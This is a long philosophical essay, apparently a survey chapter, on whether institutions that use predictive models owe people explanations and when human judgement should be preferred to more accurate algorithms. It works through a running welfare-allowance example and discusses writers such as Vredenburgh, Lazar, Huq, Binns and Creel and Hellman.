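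This example probably makes the proposal look easier to carry out than it usually would be, since the Australian rule was a single division. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests fitting a simpler model that imitates the complex one and using the simpler model's rules to explain the complex model's decisions. The office could then keep the accuracy of the complex model. But if the two models disagree about the applicant's case, the office will have explained a decision that it did not make. How often such explanations mislead is partly an empirical question. Vredenburgh accepts that some models may allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and she thinks what follows from this depends on what is at stake.

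When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or decides on entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to follow its rules. When the institution distributes benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, she would allow more abstract explanations, as long as nobody is much better placed than anyone else to use them. People also have less need of an explanation when they have alternatives. For example, if lenders use many different scoring methods, an applicant depends less on understanding any one of them.

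### Uses of prediction that the argument leaves alone

This argument does not apply to many uses of predictive models. Forecasting rain or estimating when a bridge will need repair involves no decision about a person. Film recommendations do, but little is at stake. People can also leave many private arrangements if they dislike the rules. Even for job applications, Vredenburgh does not insist that every rejected candidate should get an explanation. She points to American discrimination law, under which an employer must justify its method if there is a suspicious statistical pattern, such as one group being hired at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group.

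Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Patients cannot easily avoid hospitals and the stakes are high, but a model that looks for a tumour in a scan does not apply a rule that the patient could have followed or voted against. The patient needs the right answer, so Alex London's argument for accuracy seems to apply fully. Using a model to decide who gets the last intensive care bed is different, because the hospital is then distributing something scarce under a rule it chose.

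The two positions therefore conflict most sharply over cases like the allowance office. London's argument covers the office's predictions about illness, but the office also has power over people who can't apply elsewhere. The part of the case for explanation that concerns agency is weaker here because an applicant can do little to change how long she will be ill, though she can still correct her records, object to the rule, and plan for a year without the money.

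Vredenburgh acknowledges that a ban on all complex models would sacrifice too much, since accurate ones can help to distribute benefits fairly. But her method does not determine how many extra errors are acceptable for the sake of an explanation. Her test is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the right. Those affected include the 250 applicants a year whom the caseworkers misjudge and the model would get right. They could object that the office is sacrificing their allowance so that other people can understand a refusal. Her best answer is probably that these applicants cannot know in advance that they will be among the 250, and that they too would want a way to object if the model went wrong. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how many wrong refusals an explanation would help to reverse.

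### Autonomy, democracy and trust

Several philosophers argue for a duty to explain on other grounds, and they disagree about who is owed the explanation. Vaassen (2022) argues from autonomy. In Buijsman's summary, people need explanations to keep shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. On this view, the institution owes the explanation to the person it makes the decision about, much as in Vredenburgh's account of agency. An explanation would matter to a teacher even if she had no complaint about her score, because she has to decide whether to retrain, move to another school or leave the profession.

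*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) is mainly about power, meaning one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Computational systems can concentrate this power. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only by making law or going through the courts. Now the head of a company whose risk assessment tool is used in dozens of jurisdictions can do so by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

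According to Lazar, good results alone do not make such power permissible. The people who hold it must also use it in the right way (legitimacy) and have the right to use it at all (authority), which usually comes from a democratic process. He argues that neither is possible in secret. Suppose a town picks a thousand litter constables at random by computer, notifies only them, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, the passer-by cannot tell her from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

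Lazar therefore thinks that those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person the decision concerns. If an official reaches the right decision in an illegitimate way, everyone else has a complaint even if that person does not. The official need not send an explanation with every decision, as long as any reasonably competent citizen could get one and use it to judge whether the system followed proper rules, used suitable evidence, treated like cases alike, and was authorized at every step. Lazar would also want to know whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and whether the engineers picked the model arbitrarily from several that performed equally well but would have harmed different people.

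Some people would take the more accurate medical treatment even if nobody could explain it. Lazar replies that citizens would have reason to get rid of a dictator even if he were wise and kind and governed well. He accepts that opacity is more tolerable in medicine, because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Governments and companies that use predictions to control people often meet none of these conditions. These seem to be the right conditions, although they also imply that opacity would be more tolerable in a trustworthy allowance office with a well-tested model.

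Lazar's view has a practical advantage when people would exploit an explanation. If a tax office told each taxpayer which patterns made it suspect fraud, dishonest taxpayers would avoid those patterns. The office could instead explain its model in confidence to elected representatives, but this would not help an honest taxpayer whom the model had wrongly flagged. Buijsman finds the same problem in proposals to disclose a system's goals, performance and biases without explaining its inner workings. These disclosures help people object to the system as a whole, but someone who thinks it went wrong only in her case may lack the information to challenge it.

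The obligation to explain may also rest on trust. When a customer gives a company her data, the company cannot tell her everything its algorithms will later do with them, so she consents to incomplete terms. Her consent is reasonable only if she can rely on the company to treat her properly in situations neither of them foresaw. On this view, a promise to explain afterwards helps make that reliance reasonable, and the company owes the explanation to the person who trusted it. This argument covers voluntary dealings that Vredenburgh's leaves out. It is less convincing for a welfare office, since someone who needs an allowance has hardly consented to anything. Lazar doubts that consent can justify much even with private platforms, because people often have no reasonable alternative, and because one person's data let a company draw conclusions about others who never agreed.

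### Checking outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would promote fairness and autonomy and help people notice wider social harm, but she doubts that opaque systems can supply the kind of explanation these purposes require. Explaining an event means, at least in part, identifying something that made a difference to it. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long history of loans, and this might be true in the sense that she would have got the mortgage if she had one. But the bank may count loan history because it shows that people handle credit responsibly, or because people with a long history tend to be rich. The second reason is less fair, and the applicant can't tell from the explanation which one applies.

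She sees three obstacles to a right to an explanation. First, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably find out which facts made the difference in a complex model. Second, people often want the reasons for a decision, and a machine has no more reasons for its output than a cloud has for raining. Third, a right to explanations of this depth would force banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more about their decisions than bank managers or actuaries ever had to. She recommends judging automated systems by their effects on people. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works.

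In some cases this works well. Taylor mentions the British exam grades of 2020, which the authorities calculated partly from each school's expected performance after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. Pupils at weaker schools got lower grades. That pattern would have been objectionable even if nobody could have explained any single grade. But an able pupil at a weak school could not work out from the pattern what her own grade should have been, which she needed to know for her university application.

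The proposal also needs a measure of the outcome that does not come from the system. The allowance office has one, but the Houston district defined an effective teacher by her score, so it could not have used its records of effective teachers to discover that the scores were wrong. Taylor concedes that someone would still have to work out how well attention to outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy.

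Taylor is right about machines and reasons, but this doesn't help the institution much, because the people who designed the system had reasons for their choices. She replies that companies often keep those reasons secret too, and that it is sensible to judge a secretive company by its results until it becomes more open. That may be good advice for an outsider who has no power over the company. But it fails as an objection to a right to explanation, because that right would require the company to disclose its reasons, and letting secrecy excuse institutions from giving reasons would most benefit those with the worst ones.

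### When an explanation that people can check costs accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object to the foundation of Vredenburgh's argument, the interest in self-advocacy. An explanation helps someone stand up for her interests only if it reflects how the institution really decided and she can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy whenever the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and cannot set them in advance. They find the same conflict in human decisions and in AI systems, and conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation.

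A publisher who has to choose one novel from 200 manuscripts partly finds out what she is looking for by reading them. If every rejected author could demand the true reason and check it, she would be safer choosing by length, spelling and the sales of the author's last book. She could fully explain choices made this way, but she would probably publish worse novels.

The objection is weak where the criteria already exist. The allowance office's rule about contributions is written down before anyone applies, and explaining how the office applied it doesn't make the decision less accurate. The Houston district had also fixed its criterion, growth in test scores, and letting teachers check the calculation would have ended SAS's secrecy without making any score less accurate. Predicting how long an illness will last is an intermediate case. The law defines a long illness, but someone has to discover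 which signs predict one, and a model may find signs that nobody could have listed beforehand. Even so, the loss of accuracy from requiring an explanation may be small, if the studies Buijsman cites on this trade-off are a guide.

Vredenburgh could reply that she asks only for general rules and reasons, which are much easier to provide than a full and verifiable account. But the other half of the objection still applies, because an office could publish an attractive general rule and follow a different one, and an applicant who had only the general rule would never find out. The court in Houston rejected general descriptions of the method for much the same reason. So the general explanations Vredenburgh proposes need some means of verification, such as an independent auditor with access to the model, and her calculation should include the cost of that verification.

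Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness or trust can still require institutions to give a full explanation in particular cases. For example, legality would presumably require a court to give reasons for convicting someone, however well it would decide without giving them.

### A general right or a duty in some cases

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the general right most directly. They argue that each version they consider, including a right to have a particular official decision explained and a right to an account of the whole automated system, is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some other measure at achieving what its supporters want. They also think it is arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar questions of social and scientific policy.

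The charge of arbitrariness does not apply to Vredenburgh, who says that her argument covers any institution of the right kind, whether or not it uses a computer. The charge that the right is superfluous is more serious. Suppose that anyone refused an allowance could have a doctor and a judge decide her case afresh, without seeing the model's score. She would not need to know why the model scored her low, because the new decision would not depend on that score. This might protect her better than an explanation with no appeal. Vredenburgh says that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process. But she adds that an appeal is of little use to people who do not know whether to bring one, and a fresh hearing for every refusal would be expensive.

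Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are must differ between institutions, and it affects which model leads to fewer errors. In 1,000 cases, the interpretable model is right 790 times and the opaque one 800 times. Suppose the interpretable model's explanations lead 40 wrongly refused applicants to appeal and win who would otherwise have given up, but also help 15 rightly refused applicants win their appeals. The office then ends the year with 185 errors instead of 210, while the opaque model would have left it with 200. If the explanations corrected only ten wrong refusals and led to five wrong decisions on appeal, the total would be 205, and the opaque model would still be more accurate. Offices could count such appeals, and anyone who cares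 only about accuracy should want them to.

Buijsman defends explanations partly on this ground. An applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think the office drew the wrong conclusion, but she can't argue against its reasoning without knowing what it was. Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent the same mistake from happening again. He thinks institutions can still use opaque models if they can explain their decisions, so he advises against systems that largely make the decision and leave a person to check the output.

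These objections defeat a right to have every prediction explained, but institutions still have a duty to explain that depends on the kind of decision. The duty is strongest when people cannot avoid the institution, the decision takes away something important that they may be entitled to, and a well-informed challenge could change the result. A government office in this position should tell the person which rule it applied, which facts about her it used, and why it considers those facts a fair basis for the decision. It should also let an adviser verify the answer. It owes the public an account of the system and of who authorized it. A hospital that uses a well-tested model to read a scan owes its patient much less explanation of how the model works.

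In the allowance office, the duty to explain applies mostly to refusals. Suppose the opaque model would grant 600 of the 1,000 applications and refuse 400, and that 50 of the grants and 150 of the refusals would be wrong. The office could let the grants stand, since the successful applicants have nothing to contest, and give the public figures on wrongful payments. It could pass the other 400 files to caseworkers, who would decide them without the score and write down reasons that each refused applicant could dispute. The office would have to accept that the caseworkers might well make more than 150 mistakes in those files.

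## The case for leaving some decisions to people who err more

If the allowance office sent its refusals to caseworkers so that applicants would get reasons they could dispute, it would be keeping human judgement because the model is opaque. People who hold the third position would keep human judgement for some decisions even if the model were transparent. To test this position, suppose the office buys a better model that is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and gives an explanation of every result that the applicant can follow and check. The caseworkers are still right in only 670. Any argument for the caseworkers that no longer holds in this case depended on the old model's errors or opacity.

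One popular argument for human judgement is that experienced people notice disastrous mistakes that a machine would miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this plausible for now but expect it to become weaker as the technology improves. Anyone who wants to keep human judgement permanently therefore needs an argument that does not depend on machines making mistakes.

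### What is particular about a case

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system that assessed whether sick people should get a caregiver from the state. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor who visited an amputee recorded none because the foot was missing. A person deciding the case would have seen at once that this answer defeated the purpose of the question.

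The example is a good reason to distrust rigid forms, but not to prefer the caseworkers to the more accurate model. If an unusual fact affects how long an illness will last and the model has no field for it, the model may well predict wrongly, but its 50 errors already include that one. The caseworkers make 330 errors even though they can consider any fact.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, identifies a more demanding idea behind such complaints, which he calls individual justice. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. A statistical model cannot, however accurate it is, because it computes its result from other people's cases.

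People probably cannot provide individual justice either when they are making a prediction. A caseworker who reads about a back injury and expects it to last eighteen months is relying on other back injuries she has seen. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes this objection and adds that a program can also consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. So individual justice seems to require something nobody can provide when the question is how long an illness will last. It makes more sense when the question is whether to hold an applicant to a deadline she missed for an unusual reason, because the caseworker can weigh that reason without estimating anything.

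Deciding which cases are similar can take judgement. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that algorithmic systems operating on their own are procedurally unjust where background conditions are unjust, because they use too crude a standard of relevant similarity. Suppose two applicants each have a year without medical records, one because she was well and the other because the only clinic in her town had closed. A caseworker who knows the town would treat the two gaps differently. But an office that learned about the clinic could also correct the model's data, which would help everyone else in the town. This is a reason for people to keep asking which similarities matter, and they can do that without deciding every case themselves.

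Binns also sees a problem with giving human attention to only some people. If the office interviews only applicants whose scores fall near the cut-off, someone far below it gets no interview, although her circumstances may be the most unusual. Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, since two caseworkers who judge each applicant entirely on her merits may reach opposite conclusions about similar people.

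### Judging people by forecast

Geddes (2022) raises a related objection to judging people by forecasts at all. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, she argues that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, while legal judgment has traditionally relied on a close picture of the individual. She thinks the growing use of these algorithms in courts is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

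The objection is clearest when an official has to establish what someone did. Suppose an office finds that 95 percent of the claimants in one building hid their earnings, and it cuts off a claimant there whom it has not investigated. The office has a 95 percent chance of being right. But the percentage would look the same whether or not this claimant had been honest, whereas a payslip in her name would probably exist only if she had taken a job. Philosophers call evidence like the payslip sensitive to the truth. Huq illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screen is blue 90 percent of the time. The absent owner who bets that it is blue will probably be right, but a friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has better evidence. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner's mistake needs no further explanation, while the friend should ask whether something is wrong with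 her eyes.

Huq accepts that this matters for deterrence, since people have no reason to obey a rule if the punishment does not depend on what they do. He then argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no complaint. But the honest claimant does seem to have one, because she has an interest in living under rules that leave her alone if she stays honest, and the office has taken that protection away. She would have the same complaint even if the figure were 99 percent and the office explained it to her perfectly.

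A forecast is different because there is no past act for the evidence to track. Huq sees no obvious objection to using population data for bail and parole when governments already use it to require seat belts and vaccinations. But a seat belt law puts the same small burden on everyone, while a bail court may jail one person because of what other people did after their release. That heavier burden needs a better justification than usefulness on average.

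Even so, this objection gives little reason to prefer human judges. Under bail law, officials have to predict what a defendant will do, and a judge who relies on experience is also forecasting, only less accurately. Anyone who thinks it wrong to jail people on a forecast should want the court to stop forecasting, whether a judge or an algorithm does it. The allowance office could stop forecasting by paying every applicant who is ill until a doctor finds that she has recovered. The office would need more medical examinations and would pay for some short illnesses, but nobody would lose money because of how long other people's illnesses had lasted. A bail court would find it harder to stop, because without forecasts it might have to treat everyone on the same charge alike. It would then either jail many harmless people or release a few whom it has reason to fear.

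### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgement on grounds of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions, so that the two sides could always, in some meaningful sense, change places. They call this role-reversibility. Someone judging under this condition can think "that could have been me", and the judgement becomes a form of self-rule that citizens exercise over one another as equals.

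Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, where jurors and defendants might one day be in each other's position. They think this explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to preserve it, though they do not claim that anyone invented the jury for this reason. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot jurors when robots also stand trial as defendants.

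Improving the model can't answer this argument, because the model will never fall ill and apply for an allowance. However, it is unclear how likely a decision-maker must be to change places with the person they are judging. A caseworker in the allowance office could easily become an applicant. A well-paid judge who sentences a homeless teenager for stealing food is subject to the same law on theft, but she is very unlikely to be in his position. If being subject to the same law is enough, role-reversibility is a weak requirement, but if it takes a realistic chance of changing places, many human judges don't meet it.

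Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end could be restraint. Officials who can never be subject to the rules may be tempted to make them harsh or to favour their own class, and the risk of being judged under the same rules discourages this. A model has no class to favour, and the legislators who approve it can still be subject to it. On this reading, human judges need role-reversibility because of weaknesses that the model does not share.

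The reply is less effective if judgement by an equal is valuable for its own sake, but then someone has to say how much it is worth. In the allowance office, keeping the caseworkers would mean 280 more wrong decisions a year than using the better model. An applicant would probably not accept a 33 percent chance of a wrong decision, rather than a 5 percent chance, just to have a fellow citizen decide. A defendant on trial for murder might think differently about a jury. A conviction declares on behalf of the community that he has done wrong, so he has more reason to want members of that community to decide.

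### Someone to answer for the decision

People are responsible for a decision if their choices and duties led to it, but they are answerable for it only if they can be asked for their own reasons, see that those reasons were bad, accept blame and put things right. A model cannot do any of this, even if it comes with a perfect explanation. An applicant who is one of the 50 errors might understand exactly why the office refused her and still find that nobody made the mistake, because the engineer never saw her file, the caseworker did not make the estimate, and the manager only bought the system.

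*When is automated decision making legitimate?* similarly argues that software in general tends to disperse accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision. People can often dispute a decision more effectively when an identifiable person has the power to make it.

Pamuk notes in *Beyond Transparency* that automation can remove the personal contact in which people speak up for themselves, and that this contact can protect them from the state's power over their lives. Pamuk describes "Catch and Revoke", a visa policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under it, an AI tool reviewed foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence against them or explain how it used the tool.

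She wants those who run such a system to justify it to the public as a whole, by standards the public has set politically, and to take responsibility for how it distributes benefits and burdens. She doesn't propose returning every decision to an official. Her approach may make it clearer who is responsible for the allowance office's errors. A minister who knowingly approves a model that will be wrong 50 times a year has accepted those errors, even without knowing whom they will affect. It is much harder to say who accepted the caseworkers' 330 errors, which nobody counts.

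This system-level answerability may leave the individual applicant with no one to speak to. The office could assign her file to an official who would have to hear her and admit and correct any mistake, even if someone else had made the original decision. So answerability requires a person at some point, but that person need not predict how long the illness will last. The official would also need real power to change the result. Otherwise the office would only be naming someone to take the blame for a choice made elsewhere. It is unclear how often human reviewers actually exercise judgement.

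The same chapter mentions the hundreds of British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud over twenty years, based on records from faulty software. The people in those courts could have been asked for their reasons. Answerability gives a wronged person someone to hold to account, but it can take decades to help her.

### Mercy and unfinished standards

An applicant misses an application deadline by nine days because she was at her dying father's bedside. The rules make no exception. A caseworker who accepts the application anyway is deciding that this sort of reason ought to count, not predicting anything. The next week another applicant is late because he was too frightened to open his letters, and the caseworker has to decide again. Each decision applies the deadline and also helps to settle what it means.

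Here it makes no sense to call a model 95 percent accurate, because no record contains the right answers. Engineers could train a model on caseworkers' earlier decisions about whether to waive the deadline. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes this kind of automation, in which a program learns to reproduce people's informal judgements. Such a model might copy the caseworkers very well, but it would also reproduce their prejudices and keep applying the standard they used in those earlier decisions.

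Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They place this view in a long tradition of thought about criminal justice that includes Aristotle and Seneca, and they argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. This is plausible, since someone who can imagine being on trial may be more willing to spare a defendant.

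Adding rules can't replace mercy, because mercy means granting people something they aren't entitled to. An office could add a rule that a death in the family extends an application deadline by two weeks. That would be sensible, but the applicant would then be entitled to the extension and would no longer need mercy. The rule would still exclude a man who missed the deadline because he was frightened, and anyone else with a reason nobody had thought of. More rules would cover more of these cases, but someone would still have to exercise mercy in the rest.

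A more serious objection is that people exercise mercy unevenly. One caseworker may accept a late application while another refuses it, and an applicant who cries may do better than one who is too proud to. This is hard to reconcile with the equal treatment that people expect from a public office. Caseworkers could write down their reasons for each exception and share them with colleagues, so that the standard could develop while depending less on who was at the desk. Some unevenness would remain, and perhaps nothing could remove it all without turning mercy back into a rule.

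Huq, the leading critic of a right to a human decision, partly agrees with its defenders on this point. He notes that the designers of a machine-learning tool have to specify its goal in full, whereas human decision-makers can leave the law's aims partly open and let them develop. He thinks other parts of the political system could provide this openness, so it does not give an individual a right to a human decision. But he also says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future, and that this excludes them from much of the work of civil and criminal courts. He therefore rejects Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett's proposal for automated "micro-directives", which he thinks assumes that the law pursues a single goal such as efficiency.

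Huq describes this as a technical limit of the tools, but it is not only technical. Even with more data and better engineering, someone would still have to decide whether fear of opening letters is a good excuse.

### When the same person loses everywhere

A different argument for human judgement depends on the pattern of errors across a whole society. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) first ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they settle on using a method that serves the decision-maker's own ends badly. Their example is a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. She will probably hire worse staff, but Creel and Hellman do not think she has wronged the applicants she ignored, since she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. They make exceptions,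 such as when she promised to use other criteria. They also hold that choosing by race is wrong for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes the stricter view that if a decision matters enough, the decision-maker should be able to justify the method out of respect for the people it affects, even if they can try elsewhere. This seems closer to what most people would say to the manager. But most of Creel and Hellman's argument does not depend on which view of the manager is right.

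If every employer ignored people without purple shoelaces, someone who didn't wear them couldn't find work. Creel and Hellman argue that such exclusion becomes a moral problem when one algorithm, or several similar ones, replaces thousands of people who each had their own good and bad criteria. They cite a report that more than a third of the 100 largest American companies use the same product, HireVue, to screen candidates.

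An invented example shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, whose managers wrongly reject one qualified applicant in five. If their errors are independent, all five will reject a given person with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about three of the 10,000 will get no offer. If all five employers instead use a model that wrongly rejects only one in ten but always gives the same result for the same person, the number of wrongful rejections falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but 1,000 people get no offer. Explaining the model to these people would not get them a job, although it might help some of them change whatever led to their rejection.

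The comparison makes the managers look better than they are, because human errors are not independent. If 500 of the qualified applicants had an accent that all five managers disliked, those 500 would also get no offers. To know which arrangement is worse, an employer would need to measure how much the managers' errors overlap, and the answer might differ by industry.

Competition between vendors may not prevent the problem, because different models can learn the same mistakes from the same data. Creel and Hellman discuss a system for detecting pneumonia in lung scans that seemed to work well at the hospital where it was trained. But it had learned to recognize the word "PORTABLE", which portable scanners stamped on their images, because patients scanned with those machines were more likely to have pneumonia. Good data are expensive, so rival developers often use the same few collections.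 Creel and Hellman cite a finding that the patients in studies of medical deep learning came disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

They encourage governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a whole sector, and they propose adding some randomness to the algorithms. Neither remedy requires a return to human decisions. In the example, five models that each err independently one time in ten would probably leave nobody without an offer, which is better than the managers could do. This is therefore an argument for variety, and human judgement is valuable here only because it already provides variety and independent models may be hard to build.

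A similar problem arises at the allowance office, because applicants have no other office to apply to. If a wrongly refused applicant applies again with the same file, the model will refuse her again, whereas a new caseworker might approve her.

### The variation between caseworkers

But the applicant may have needed that fresh chance only because of who first opened her file. Average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. If two caseworkers are each right 67 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which has a probability of 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 44 percent. In roughly 440 of the 1,000 applications, the result would depend on which of them decided. They would disagree less often if they tended to make the same mistakes, but then the second caseworker would also be less likely to correct a wrongful refusal by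 the first.

Two applicants with identical illnesses can get different decisions, and neither can plan around a standard that changes from one caseworker to the next. People who care about equality should find this troubling even if the average number of errors stays the same. A fixed model applies the same standard to both applicants. Judges and caseworkers can reduce the variation by deciding in groups, which also removes some errors. If their errors were independent, a majority of three caseworkers would be right about 745 times in 1,000, and a majority of five about 795 times. But the office would have to pay five people to read every file and would still be no more accurate than the first model, which was right 800 times.

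The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq looks for a principle that could justify such a right in general and doesn't find one. On accuracy, he cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that using a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 percent to 10. In such cases, a right to a human decision would lead to worse decisions.

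Huq then considers the value of taking part. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting people contest a decision. It can correct errors, and it can respect a person's dignity whether or not the result changes. Only the second reason would still count against the more accurate model. Huq tries to weaken it by pointing to the right to a lawyer. Defendants who have lawyers usually let them do the speaking, so he thinks the law protects a defendant's choice of representative more than any interest in taking part personally. He admits that he has no complete answer to someone who believes that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation. His example also only partly supports his argument, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still expects a person to be listening.

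Huq is equally sceptical of the argument that people give reasons and models don't. He argues that officials often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a model's designers build their reasons into it before it is applied to anyone's case. But common practice in American government doesn't establish that an office may take away someone's income without giving reasons, and Huq himself treats existing practice as only a rough guide to moral value.

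Huq's most practical argument concerns the use of scarce resources. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq argues that having officials check every case would probably increase the total number of errors, even though a check caught the one in Taylor's case, and that the agency would do more good by spending the same hours testing the system. He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning at least that the tool does not rely on flawed data and meets normal industry standards.

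This rules out a general right to have a person make every decision. But it would be harsh to leave Taylor without housing and tell her that a better system will help future applicants. An agency can test its system and also reopen a file when someone points to a specific error. That is much cheaper than having a person decide every case, and it would have been enough to help Taylor.

### What people think is fair

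Some people would prefer a human decision however accurate the algorithm is. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, which is known as the human-AI fairness gap. Huq gives an example of such feelings changing a city's policy. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

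*When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that most institutions can't work well unless people regard them as legitimate, and that people resist institutions they don't consider legitimate. If applicants distrust the allowance office so much that they stop applying, its accuracy on the applications it receives won't help them.

But a preference for human judges does not show that their decisions are fairer. Some people may think a human judge is fairer because they assume she makes fewer mistakes. Their preference rests on a belief about accuracy, and it should change when they learn the error rates. Others may still prefer her after learning that she errs more, perhaps because they want someone to answer for the result. That reason has to be judged on its merits. An experiment can separate the two groups by varying who decides and how accurate the decision is, but it can't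 show whether the second group's reason is a good one. The residents of Flint may have been sincere, but some were still left with bad pipes that the tool would have found.

People do not always feel more respected by a human than by a machine. Huq mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that some users find easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. He suggests that welfare claimants, who often face contempt for claiming, might find an automated system less humiliating. If feeling respected were enough to make a procedure fair, those claimants would have an argument for replacing caseworkers with automated systems.

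### Sentencing, diagnosis and credit

Most of these arguments apply to criminal sentencing. A sentence condemns someone for a past act, so it matters that the judge is a person who can answer for the decision, could in principle be a defendant herself, and can show mercy. Sentencing also involves questions that data can't settle, such as how much a terrible childhood should count. Predicting whether the defendant will offend again is a separate task, and a model may do it better than the judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

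Courts have so far mostly used AI to assist judges. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot in which language models help judges write verdicts in criminal cases. The Dutch tool seems more worrying, because in a verdict a judge says what the defendant did and why he deserves his punishment. Leaving sentencing to humans also has a drawback, because judges vary and a defendant may get several more years in prison as a result. Courts that keep the decision human therefore have a strong reason to compare their judges' sentences and ask the judges to explain large differences.

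Very little of the case for human judgement applies to medical diagnosis. A patient gains nothing from having her scan read by someone who could also get cancer, and it makes no sense to ask for a merciful diagnosis. She does need someone to answer for a missed tumour, but a hospital can provide that while using the model. Shared errors are still a danger. If every hospital in a region uses models trained on the same records, a second opinion may repeat the first one's error. The choice of treatment depends on the patient's values, which is a reason to leave it to her but not a reason to prefer the doctor's judgement to the model's.

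Credit lies somewhere between the two. A lender forecasts whether a borrower will repay, and a refusal does not condemn her. A private lender has no obvious duty to lend to her out of mercy. Being refused by one bank for a silly reason is therefore a fairly small complaint, as long as another bank might say yes. But if all the banks buy their scores from the same company, or from rivals that trained their models on the same data, she may have nowhere else to go. A human loan officer at one of those banks could help her, but so could a bank that used a different model.

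## Whether people are less opaque than algorithms

The duty to explain and the preference for human judgement both seem to depend on people being able to say why they decided as they did. If they can't, an allowance office that drops a model because it is opaque and gives the files back to its caseworkers will still be relying on an opaque process.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it is a double standard to require more transparency from algorithms than from people. People accept the decisions of judges, doctors and loan officers although nobody, including the decision-maker, can trace the mental processes behind them. For example, a judge may believe a witness partly because of his manner, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. Judges give a short statement of what counted for and against a decision. An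 opaque model can come with a similar statement, so it is unfair to demand more of it.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to the demand that someone must be able to inspect a model's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that would substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think no human decision-maker could meet that standard.

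They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people want to hear that reason rather than a description of her brain cells. A car insurer could explain its model at a similar level by telling a driver that her night trips raised her predicted risk, or that she would have got the lowest rate if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night.

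### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence against human self-knowledge comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

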